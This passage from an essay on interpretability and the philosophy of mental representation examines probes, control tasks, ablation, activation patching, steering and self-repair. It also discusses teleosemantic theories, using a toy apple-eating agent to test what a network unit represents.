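An obvious objection is that a decoder for the retina's output does exist, because the rest of the brain uses that output to identify objects. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which anyone with the key can read. So a format is usable only relative to some reader, and a linear probe is just a guess about what that reader can decode. The guess may be too strict for brains, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions. It may also be too lenient, because a neuron usually receives input from only a few of the cells that the probe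 uses.

### Control tasks

If the activations preserve which word the model is processing, a powerful enough probe can learn each word's usual part of speech for itself, and its accuracy will be weak evidence about the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by memorization alone.

They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

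| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one also learned nearly all the random tags, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because word identity is easier to read from that layer.

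*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the score because a control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, though in English it can be either. The best way to solve such a task is to memorise the answers, so it is an odd comparison for a task that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the score was misleading. A method that uses a prompt to extract parts of speech from a language model got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. The score therefore ranked it as the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite.

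Researchers still use control tasks, and the better ones target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes for hidden states from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Each probe predicts whether copying a state into another run of the model will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states from the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they must use some information besides position.

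*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to indicate that a state "genuinely encodes the target property". That is reasonable if "encodes" means that the property is easy to read, but it doesn't show that anything in the network reads it. The researcher chose the property, supplied the labels and trained the probe, all from outside the network. A probe therefore supports only what Baker and colleagues call a "how possibly" explanation, an account of how the network could produce its behaviour. For example, a probe would read redness from unit A perfectly, although nothing in the agent does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in human vision. Researchers can decode the category of an object from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people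 categorise it.

### Harding's criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding (2023) makes a careful attempt to define what it would mean for a language model to use information. Harding divides the network after any chosen layer into an upstream part, which turns an input into an activation vector *h*, and a downstream part, which turns *h* into an output.

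Harding proposes three criteria that activations must meet to represent a property. They must carry information about the property (Information), which a successful probe is enough to establish. The system must use this information to perform its task (Use). The activations must also be able to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as elements shared by many philosophical theories, not as a complete definition.

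To test Use, we should remove the information, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. It is hard to say what counts as removing the information, because researchers know every multiplication the downstream part performs but not how it extracts the number of a noun or the gender of a pronoun. Harding's solution is to use probes as stand-ins for the downstream part. To be a plausible stand-in, a probe must succeed at extracting the information, should be no larger than necessary, and should perhaps be linear. Control tasks help here too, because they exclude probes that work by memorising, which the downstream part presumably doesn't do.

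An ablation, on this account, is a change from *h* to *a*(*h*) that meets two conditions. First, every plausible probe *g* for the property must become less certain:

H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*)).

If a probe gave a noun a 99% chance of being singular and now gives it 50%, its uncertainty has risen from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. Second, probes for every other property must give nearly the same answers as before. Harding writes this as

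D(*g*′(*h*) ‖ *g*′(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0,

where *g*′ is a probe for some other property and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

The second condition matters because one set of activations can carry many properties at once. Suppose a model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". We suspect that it uses the information that "man" is singular. We reduce that information and, as we predicted, the model no longer prefers either verb. But the same change may also have disrupted information about which words belong together. The model could then have failed to identify the verb's subject while still using information about number.

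Even a clean ablation is evidence that the model uses the information only if it makes the output worse "in an expected way". After losing information about grammatical number, the model should give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. If it gives "was" a high probability instead, its output has changed, but not in a way that suggests it was using number.

No experiment can check every probe and every other property. Harding advises training several probes and treating them as a sample, and controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations. Evidence that the model uses the information then comes in degrees. That seems right, but it gives researchers considerable freedom, since the verdict can depend on which rival explanations they thought of.

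Pohl and colleagues' fourth requirement, "functionality", is similar. A neural response is functional as a representation of a feature when it causes behaviour related to that feature. Their example is a 1990 experiment by Salzman, Britten and Newsome, in which electrically stimulating neurons that respond most strongly to a certain direction of motion made a monkey more likely to report motion in that direction. Harding builds the protection of other properties into the test of use, whereas Pohl and colleagues deal with other features separately, through specificity and invariance.

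They also offer statistical tests for cases where nobody can intervene. One test is whether the response predicts behaviour when the feature stays the same, and another is whether the feature improves the prediction once we know the response. Unit A passes both. Among the ripe apples, the agent eats exactly those for which A fires, and once we know whether A fired, knowing whether the apple was ripe doesn't help us predict whether the agent ate it. The tests are more useful in a noisy brain, where two neurons rarely match so perfectly and the one that drives the behaviour should usually predict it better. Researchers have little reason to rely on them in an artificial network, because they can intervene directly.

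### Three ways to intervene

Iterative null-space projection tries to remove everything that a linear probe can read about a property. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, a linear probe amounts to a direction *w*, and its answer depends only on the weighted sum *w*·*h*. After training the probe, the researcher subtracts the part of each *h* that lies along *w*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*.

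Now *w*·*h*′ is zero for every input, so the probe gives the same answer every time. The researcher trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing.

The apple agent shows why one round of probing and projection may not be enough. Suppose A and B are in the same layer, and the first probe for redness puts all its weight on A. The projection sets A to zero, and the agent eats as before. Someone who stopped there would conclude that the agent doesn't use colour. A second probe would find redness in B, and after a second projection the agent would treat red apples like any others.

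If performance falls in the expected way after the projection, that is evidence that the linearly readable information was necessary. Harding cautions that nonlinear probes can sometimes still read the property afterwards, so if performance doesn't change, the downstream part may be reading the property in a way the projection missed. Harding also cautions that the projection alters any other property whose direction isn't at right angles to *w*. A common safeguard is to remove the same number of random directions and check that this lowers performance less.

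Activation patching replaces a state with one the network produced on another input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out the basic procedure. The researcher runs the network on a "clean" input that produces the behaviour and on a "corrupted" input that doesn't, copies one state from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measures how much of the behaviour returns. A typical score is

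(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the strength of the behaviour in that run. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means that it restored the behaviour completely.

Researchers can also copy activations in the opposite direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the first direction "denoising" and the second "noising". Denoising shows which states are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising shows which are necessary to maintain it. A state can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose the agent had a third unit, C, that could trigger eating just as B does. Copying B's activation from a red-apple run would make the agent eat an apple that isn't red, so B would be sufficient. But copying in the other direction would have no effect, because C would still fire for the red apple, so B would not be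 necessary. "Sufficient" here means sufficient given the rest of the network, since B would have no effect without the output it connects to.

If the two inputs differ in only one property, patching comes close to an ideal test, because it changes that property and nothing else. Such pairs are easy to find for "he" and "she" and hard to find for most things. And, as Harding points out, similar inputs don't guarantee similar states. To know that the copied state carries the right information, we have to assume that the network represented the other input correctly, which is part of what we wanted to find out. (Patching between ordinary inputs is also the basis of interchange interventions, which test a hypothesis about a whole mechanism.)

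Steering adds something to a state instead of replacing it. A simple version takes the average activation over inputs that have a property, subtracts the average over inputs that lack it, and adds the resulting vector *v* to the state, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

If adding the vector for "polite" makes a model's replies more polite, then adding it is sufficient to change the model's tone. But the model may not use that direction when it produces polite replies without the intervention. To support a claim that the direction is necessary, the researcher also has to remove it and show that the model's ordinary replies become less polite.

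### What happens to the apples

The statistical tests could not tell A from B, but interventions can.

| Intervention | On unit A | On unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy its activation from a red apple to one that isn't red | The agent still moves on | The agent eats |
| Copy its activation from an apple that isn't red to a red one | The agent still eats | The agent moves on |
| Set it to zero for all 100 apples | 90 correct decisions | 50 correct decisions |

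The agent decides correctly when it eats a ripe apple or leaves an unripe one. With both units intact, it makes 90 correct decisions, 45 of each kind. Ablating A changes nothing. Ablating B stops it from eating any apples, which is right for the 50 unripe ones and wrong for the 50 ripe ones.

Setting B to zero is not strictly an ablation in Harding's sense, which would leave a probe uncertain whether the apple is red. B is already zero for every apple that isn't red, so the probe would classify every apple as "not red" with high confidence. Holding B halfway between its two values would be closer to an ablation. The agent might then eat every apple or none, depending on the weights, but it would make 50 correct decisions either way.

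The experiment shows that the agent uses B, but not whether it uses B's information about colour or about ripeness, because no change to B can remove one and preserve the other. Harding accepts that in such cases there may be no fact about which property a state represents.

### States the network never enters

All this assumes that a network behaves after an intervention much as it does normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how this assumption can fail, using a network small enough to check by hand. Four activations feed three hidden units, and the network answers "yes" if the hidden units sum to more than zero. Two inputs are "yes" inputs and two are "no" inputs. The researchers steer the "no" inputs by adding the average "yes" state minus the average "no" state.

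| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "yes" | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second "yes" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both "no" inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First "no", steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second "no", steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes both answers to "yes", but for the first "no" input it does so through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. The result is therefore not evidence of how the network normally produces "yes".

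Such states can also have effects that a given test doesn't reveal. When Grant and colleagues add a context signal and a third possible answer to the example, the first steered state still produces "yes" while the signal is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the network gives the third answer, which it would give without steering only if the signal reached 1.

Interventions other than steering can also produce unnatural states. Suppose the natural states form a disc of radius *r* around the origin. A researcher who takes the first coordinate from the state (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gets (*r*, *r*). Each coordinate is normal, but the combined state is *r*√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues tested three popular methods on language models and found that each produced states measurably different from natural ones. Setting units to zero has the same weakness, as noted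 in the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models.

An unnatural state is not always a problem. The next layer's weights may cancel the unnatural part, so that it has no effect on the layer's output. When the unnatural part does matter, researchers can try to stay closer to natural states. In the small network, moving the steered state to the nearest mixture of natural "yes" states turns off unit 3, and the answer is no longer "yes". In a simulated network, Grant and colleagues trained a patching method to keep its patched states near natural ones. This reduced a measure of the difference from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches still had the predicted effect more than 99% of the time. They admit that this only lowers the risk.

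Another reason for optimism is that Harding's definition requires very little disruption. The probes have to become less certain, but not completely uncertain, so a small change to the activations may be enough. An experimenter who multiplies a feature by 15, as Grant and colleagues report some have done, can't use this defence.

### When other components compensate

Ablation can also miss states that the network does use. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers from a language model. Attention layers move information from one word to another. When one was removed, another layer often changed its output to partly make up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly silences units during training and so encourages the network to develop backups.

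*Copy Suppression* (2023) traces part of the compensation in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model has to finish a sentence with the right one of two names, and three components called Name Mover Heads copy that name to the output. When researchers ablate all three, later components change what they contribute, and two of these account for 39% of the compensation. These two normally lower the score of a word that earlier components have promoted. Without the Name Mover Heads, they have less to suppress, so the right name's score falls less than it otherwise would. At least some of this "self-repair" is therefore a side effect of the components' normal behavior and needs no backup system.

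Because of self-repair, a network may be using a state even when ablating it has no effect. But self-repair rarely hides the whole effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual attention heads over a million tokens of text and found that the repair was imperfect, leaving a small but noticeable effect. Researchers can also patch the state into a run that lacks it, since a state with a backup may be sufficient without being necessary, or they can ablate several components together. Brain lesion research offers a precedent for ablating components together. *Methods matter*, a primer on brain lesions, describes two areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals that permanently lose one of them have only temporary difficulty, but those that lose both have lasting difficulty.

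Another reply is conceptual. Whether a network used a state depends on what the intact network did, not on how it repairs itself after damage. If a head supplied the right name before the ablation, the network used it, even if another head could have supplied the name. Use is therefore not the same as necessity, and ablation is a good test of use only when nothing else takes over.

### The birds that sang again

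Neuroscientists have also found the reverse error. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how Ölveczky and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern. When they temporarily silenced part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats could no longer do it, which would normally count as evidence that the skill needs that area. But after Ölveczky accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection, he decided to test the effect of permanently destroying the area, and the rats recovered the skill.

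The group found the same thing in zebra finches. Silencing an area called Nif disrupts the bird's song at once, but Hu and colleagues note that a permanent lesion impairs it only briefly. The difference seems to be explained by HVC, another song area, which receives signals from Nif. Suddenly silencing Nif disturbed HVC's activity. After a permanent lesion, both HVC's activity and the song returned to normal within days. HVC seems to have needed some input from Nif to keep working normally, but did not need Nif to specify the song.

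Harding's second condition handles this case well. Silencing Nif removes everything it sends to HVC, including whatever keeps HVC stable, and not just information about the song. In an artificial network, the equivalent precaution is to replace a unit's activation with its average, or with its value on another input, instead of setting it to zero, so that later layers receive roughly the amount of input they usually get.

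Hu and colleagues compare the finches' recovery to self-repair in language models, but the finches took days to recover, and their brains could adjust in that time. A language model compensates within a single run, with no change to its weights. Nif may therefore have contributed to the song until the brain found another way to produce it, an explanation that isn't available for the model.

Each of these problems affects some interventions more than others, which is a reason to combine interventions. *From Approximation to Emergence* considers the evidence strong when patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the components preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Harding suggests judging an intervention by its effect on the predictions of each later layer in turn, rather than on the final output, so that later compensation is less likely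 to hide the effect. Hu and colleagues want researchers to say in advance what operation a component performs, and which later quantities should change and which should not. A sudden shock to everything downstream, like the one that silenced the finches, would be unlikely to match such a specific prediction.

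## The view that a representation must have a function and be able to be wrong

A house is more likely to be on fire if smoke is coming from a window, so smoke carries information about fire. If the smoke comes from a burnt dinner, a neighbour who calls the fire brigade has made a mistake. The mistake is the neighbour's, because smoke isn't supposed to indicate anything. Many philosophers conclude that carrying information isn't enough to make something a representation, since a representation can be false. On this view, the agent's use of unit B doesn't make B a representation either, unless B could also be wrong.

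Error matters because it can explain failure. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a man who misses his train because he thought it was not yet eight o'clock. If he was wrong by fifteen minutes, that also explains why he reached the platform nearly fifteen minutes late. Harding gives a hypothetical example in which BERT, an early language model, has learned to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state in the model can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun.

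### From causes to functions

The simplest causal theory holds that a state represents whatever causes it. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why the theory leaves no room for error. Suppose you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. Both cats and crumpled paper have now caused your "cat" state, so the theory implies that the state represents cats or crumpled paper, and that you were right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because every apparent mistake adds another alternative to what the state represents.

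Many attempts to explain how a representation can be wrong borrow the idea of a function from biology. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, which explains why animals have hearts now. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function because the noise didn't help animals survive. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, so a function in this sense sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet. Theories that use such functions to explain what representations stand for are called teleosemantic. In an artificial network, training can take the place of evolution.

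This is enough to distinguish unit A from unit B. Training changes a weight according to how a small change in it would affect the output. Nothing A does affects the output, so training can't have shaped what A responds to, and A has no function however well it tracks redness.

### The second orchard

B does have a function, but it is harder to say which one. Suppose we stop training the agent and move it to a second orchard, where 50 apples are ripe and green and 50 are unripe and red. It eats all the unripe apples and leaves all the ripe ones, so it makes no correct decisions, compared with 90 in the first orchard. Whether B is wrong about these apples depends on what it represents. In the table, we take an inactive B to represent "not red" or "not ripe".

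| If B stands for | B's errors in the first orchard | B's errors in the second orchard |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0 |
| Ripe | 10 | 100 |

Either B misrepresents the ripeness of every apple in the second orchard, or it represents their colour correctly and the agent fails because the red apples are no longer the ripe ones.

Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state gets this function when learning or evolution recruits it to indicate something and to cause a movement. In his strict sense, B indicates redness if an apple that makes B fire is certain to be red, given normal background conditions. In the first orchard, an apple that made B fire was certain to be red but had only a 90% chance of being ripe. So B never indicated ripeness and can't have acquired the function of indicating it. On this account, B represents colour correctly in both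 orchards.

The answer would be less clear if colour had been a perfect guide to ripeness, because B would then have indicated both colour and ripeness. Dretske discussed this problem using ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets steer them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment without oxygen, where they can live. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. That looks like a mistake, unless the magnets' function is only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly. Dretske's solution was to require learning. If our agent could keep learning new signs of ripeness, such as smell or softness, then its state's function could not be to indicate any fixed list of signs. Loewer objected that the agent stops learning when it dies, so the list is then complete. Dretske later accepted that a state can have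 content without learning, but still required learning for content that explains behaviour.

Ruth Millikan works out what a state represents by looking at its consumer, the system that uses it. When a beaver splashes its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the splash stands for danger, even if most splashes are false alarms. In the apple agent, the consumer is the part of the network that controls eating. Training kept the connection from B to this part because of the rewards for eating, which came only when the apple was ripe. So B stands for ripeness, and in the second orchard it is wrong every time.

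Pietroski invented the kimu to show an odd consequence of Millikan's account. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers, and so they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. Millikan's account therefore implies that the new brain state represents the absence of snorf and not the colour red, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would readily approach a group of them around a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. Other critics object that her account makes contents too specific. A fly does a frog no good if it is infected or if a crow is nearby, so the frog's state might represent "uninfected food with no crow about".

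On Karen Neander's account, a state represents what evolution or learning selected its producer to respond to. Frogs snap at anything small, dark and moving. Millikan says the state that triggers the snap represents frog food. Neander says it represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eyes and brain can't respond to nutritional value, and evolution can't select for a sensitivity that doesn't exist. The state can still be wrong, as when a frog with a certain kind of brain damage tries to catch an experimenter's hand. Similarly, the layers before B respond to redness and have no access to ripeness, so on her account B is right in the second orchard. It would be wrong if a red sunset made it fire for a green apple.

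Neander's answer fits how scientists usually explain vision, in which the brain works out visible surface features before anything hidden. But it also means that no state produced this way can represent a property the system detects only through its signs, and many of the claims we want to make about language models concern such properties.

### Shea's varitel semantics

Shea's theory, varitel semantics, combines a history of success with an account of how the system achieves it. It starts from what he calls a task function, which is an outcome that some process has stabilised and that the system produces robustly, meaning from many starting points and despite disturbances. The stabilising process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. Deliberate design can also supply task functions. An internal state represents a condition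 if its correlation with that condition directly explains how the system performs the task.

One of Shea's examples is a machine that moves along a line until it reaches a charging point, wherever on the line it starts. One internal quantity tracks its position, and another, which controls the wheels, tracks its distance from the charger. Recharging has kept the machine running, so reaching the charger is a task function. If noise disturbs the first quantity and the machine stops somewhere else, we can explain the failure by saying that the machine misrepresented its position.

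Suppose that an earthquake in a workshop assembled an identical machine, and another accident immediately changed where it stops. Nothing would make the new stopping place a failure rather than a new success, because the machine has no history. Shea accepts that the machine represents nothing at first, but thinks it does once it has recharged a few times. Under older teleosemantic theories that rely on evolution alone, it would have no representations however long it ran.

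For the apple agent, the stabilised outcome is eating ripe apples. B's correlation with redness helped only because redness went with ripeness, so on this account B most plausibly stands for ripeness, as it does on Millikan's. If training resumed in the second orchard, the agent would learn to leave apples when B fires and eat them when it doesn't. On this account, B would gradually come to stand for unripeness, even though it would still fire for the same apples. On Neander's account, it would stand for red throughout.

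Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, denies that representation depends on success. The paper proposes four jointly sufficient conditions for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but they still have a map. This is a good argument against tying representation to success on each occasion. It is weaker against Shea, who ties it to past success, because a printed map gets its content from the people who made it. A better test would be a state inside an animal or a network that had never helped it do anything. It is much less obvious that such a state represents anything.

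### Ramsey's job description challenge

All these accounts may attribute too much to B. Downey (2017), in *Predictive processing and the representation wars*, describes a challenge from the philosopher William Ramsey, who argues that to count as a representation, a state must do a job that we would recognise as representing before we had any theory, and describing it that way must help to explain something. For example, physics explains why a stone rolls downhill, and we explain nothing more by adding that the stone wants to reach the bottom and believes that rolling is the best way to get there.

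Ramsey argues that states that merely respond to a cause fail this test. A neuron that fires when and only when an edge is in view, and so sets off the next neuron, is a "relay circuit". B seems to be one too, since red switches it on and it switches on eating. If we replace "B represents redness" with "redness switches B on", we lose very little.

Downey argues that teleosemantics doesn't help, because it assumes that a state is a representation and only explains what it represents. Having a function and being able to fail aren't enough to make something a representation. A rifle's firing pin sometimes fails at its function, which is to ignite the primer, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. Shea, who uses the same example, explains that the pin doesn't qualify because its movement always matches the trigger's, so describing it in terms of distant goals adds nothing, whereas the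 charging machine reaches one place by many different routes. This partly answers Downey's objection, but Shea's condition comes in degrees, and B meets it only to a small degree.

In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack argues that the states of successful image classifiers do meet Ramsey's challenge. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, and there are far more possible photographs of that size than atoms in the universe, so no network could memorise the right answer for each one. A network can recognise a cat it has never seen before only if its internal states reflect how the world is organised. That seems right, but Ramsey could agree and still say that the network consists of a large number of relays.

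### Maps inside a network

A common answer to Ramsey is that some states represent as maps do. The distances between symbols on a map match the distances between places, so we can use the map in place of the land. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with things outside so that relations among the states match relations among the things. In a rat's hippocampus, place cells for neighbouring places excite each other through strong connections. In several models of route planning, the rat uses these connections to find a short path before it moves. If rats do plan this way, the cells stand in for places the rat isn't in, rather than only relaying a signal. They would then mislead the rat if somebody had rearranged the maze.

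Structural correspondences are easy to find, though. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes an imaginary case where distances among activity patterns in a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy, yet the frog doesn't represent the asteroids. Following Shea, Williams holds that representation also requires the system to exploit the correspondence. Later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match relations outside the system.

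Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first requirement. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a model answers a question about Poland's capital, certain layers add a particular vector to its activations, which changes its provisional answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory points to the models' attention heads, which compute how close activation vectors are to one another, so the relations between vectors can affect later processing. Recurrent networks, an older design, compress earlier input into a single state and have no such operation.

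The second requirement is harder to test. Chen and colleagues found directions in two language models that correspond to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates, the models got much worse at naming its country. But the models learned only from text, and the statistics of text partly mirror geography, so the models may be exploiting a match between their activations and patterns of words. Williams proposes adjusting the activations to fit either the actual capitals or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. The two probably differ for Australia, for example, which is likely to appear in text with "Sydney" more often than with its capital, Canberra. Until somebody runs this experiment, Williams seems right to conclude that representation of the real world is possible in these models but not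 yet established.

### Correcting a state

Harding's third criterion, Misrepresentation, depends on the difference between misrepresenting a property and not representing it at all. If BERT's activations carried no information about parts of speech, they couldn't misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb. When activations misrepresent a word, they carry this information in general, but the rest of the network misreads the activation for that word.

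To test for this, Harding defines a "modify" intervention, which moves the state towards an answer *q* that the researcher chooses. As with ablation, probes stand in for the rest of the network, and other properties must stay nearly the same. An intervention *a* on the activations *h* must satisfy

D(*q* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) < D(*q* ‖ *g*(*h*))

for every plausible and successful probe *g*. Suppose *q* is "certainly a noun", and a probe gives "waltzes" a 10% chance of being a noun. The divergence D is then −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits. If the intervention raises the probe's estimate to 60%, D falls to about 0.7 bits. In practice, researchers can make such changes by repeatedly nudging the activations in whichever direction reduces the probe's error.

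A "correct" intervention is a modify intervention in which *q* is the truth. On Harding's definition, a state misrepresents a property if and only if correcting it improves the output. If pushing the state towards "noun" makes BERT more confident that the sentence about waltzes is grammatical, then the state misrepresented the word. Activation patching tests something slightly different, because it shows what BERT would do with a state from a different sentence, not what it would do if it had represented this sentence correctly.

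The definition is probably too strict. Suppose BERT represents the noun "waltzes" as a verb in a sentence that is ungrammatical for some other reason, and correctly classifies the sentence as ungrammatical. Correcting the state can't turn a wrong answer into a right one, because the answer is already right, but we would still want to say that BERT misrepresented the word.

The second orchard raises a more serious difficulty. A probe trained for ripeness in the first orchard decodes B's firing as "ripe". When the agent sees a red, unripe apple, correcting the state means turning B off, after which the agent rightly moves on. By this test B misrepresented ripeness, although turning B off also changes the output of probes for colour. But a probe trained for ripeness in the second orchard decodes B's firing as "unripe", which is true of every red apple there, so there is nothing to correct even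 though the agent still eats the wrong apples. The verdict therefore depends on where we train the probe, and the probes give us no reason to choose one orchard over the other. Harding stipulates the task, whereas teleosemantic accounts at least give a reason to choose the first orchard, because the agent learned there.

### Which training counts

In pre-training, language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Many are then fine-tuned using people's ratings of their answers. Williams argues that these stages give a model different tasks. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków with little publicity, and a model still answered "Warsaw". Most people would still write "Warsaw" too, so a model with only pre-training would be succeeding at its task. For a model fine-tuned to be helpful and honest, "Warsaw" would be a failure, because the truth of its answers helped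 to stabilise its behaviour.

This is a sensible way to apply Shea's theory, but it faces the same problem as the apples example. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, just as the agent can respond only to what is red. If raters share a false belief, fine-tuning rewards the false answer. A follower of Neander might say that the model's function is to produce what raters approve of. The task of the whole model also doesn't determine what each state inside it represents. Williams notes that a model with only pre-training might keep an accurate record of capitals and use it to predict what someone who is bad at geography would write.

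Harding also asks whether learning within a prompt can establish a function, but leaves the question open. A model that sees a few examples of a new task in its prompt often starts doing the task, without any change to its weights. On Shea's account, the answer depends on whether feedback on the system's own behaviour stabilised that behaviour. Examples written by somebody else aren't feedback of this kind. An agent that tries something, reads in its prompt that it failed, and then does better is a better candidate for having acquired a function, though its new behaviour lasts only as long as the prompt. One could also say that pre-training stabilised the general ability to learn from prompts, and that states formed through such learning inherit a function from it.

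If a representation's history determines its content, two networks with identical weights could represent different things, and a network that got its weights by chance would represent nothing until it had been running for a while. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to discover what a network represents by examining only the network.

### Do interpretability methods miss error?

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online forum dialogue between John and Steve, uses this worry to criticise interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. They say that most interpretability methods look for correlations, such as a direction that is active if and only if a horse is present. But suppose that a network sometimes mistakes a cow at night for a horse. The direction that represents horses will then also be active for some cows, and a researcher may wrongly conclude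 that it represents a mixture of things. They argue that to tell these two cases apart, researchers have to ask what training optimised the direction to do.

One of several objections from readers was that we can recognise a mistake without any history, by checking the network's later predictions. If the state leads the network to predict that a flashlight will reveal brown fur, and it reveals a black and white cow, then the state was wrong. This works well when the network makes predictions that we can check. If the apple agent also estimates its reward, it will predict 0.9 from each red apple in the second orchard and get nothing, which is an error whatever B stands for. But this only shows that the prediction was wrong. We still need some way to decide whether the state behind it was false or the network derived a wrong prediction from a true state.

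Another reader doubted that past selection gives the right answer. If none of your ancestors ever saw a cow at night, evolution never selected against confusing one with a horse. This reader suggested looking at future selection instead, so that the state is wrong if later training will remove its response to cows. Shea rejects functions defined by future selection, partly because what will help a system depends on which future circumstances we consider, and partly because a future benefit can't help cause what the system does now.

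A third objection was that the tool used to find a "cat" direction may be imprecise. The direction it finds could respond to raccoons even though the network's own cat detector doesn't. Researchers have to rule this out before they attribute the error to the network. The dialogue also overstates its case, because Harding's correct intervention is an interpretability method designed to handle error, although someone has to supply the task and the true answers.

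The hardest objection for teleosemantics is that training selects whole networks, not their parts. One reader pointed out that a network could recognise objects perfectly with a component that responds to horses, cows at night, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas, if it had enough other components to tell them apart. Nothing in training would then stop that component from responding to cows, and whether its response to a cow is a mistake would depend on how the other components use that response.

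## The view that a representation explains only as part of a mechanism

The meaning of a component's response to a cow at night may depend on how the rest of the network uses that response. Many researchers think the same is true of internal states in general. On their view, a state explains behaviour only as part of a mechanism, so an explanation has to describe the mechanism.

In 2000, the philosophers Machamer, Darden and Craver gave the best-known account of mechanisms. On their account, a mechanism has parts that each do something and are organised so that together they regularly produce some result. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, small sacs in the first cell release a chemical, which crosses the gap between the cells and binds to receptors on the second. Someone who knew only that blocking the receptors stops the signal would know that the receptors matter, but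 not how the signal gets across.

Our knowledge of unit B has the same gap. Suppose there are two versions of the apple agent. In the first, B's firing directly switches on eating. In the second, a unit S prevents eating unless something silences it, and B silences S. Every intervention on B has the same result in both versions. If we stop B from firing, the agent leaves red apples alone, and if we make B fire, the agent eats apples of any colour. But the two mechanisms lead to different predictions. In the second version, silencing S would make the agent eat every apple it sees.

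### Levels of explanation

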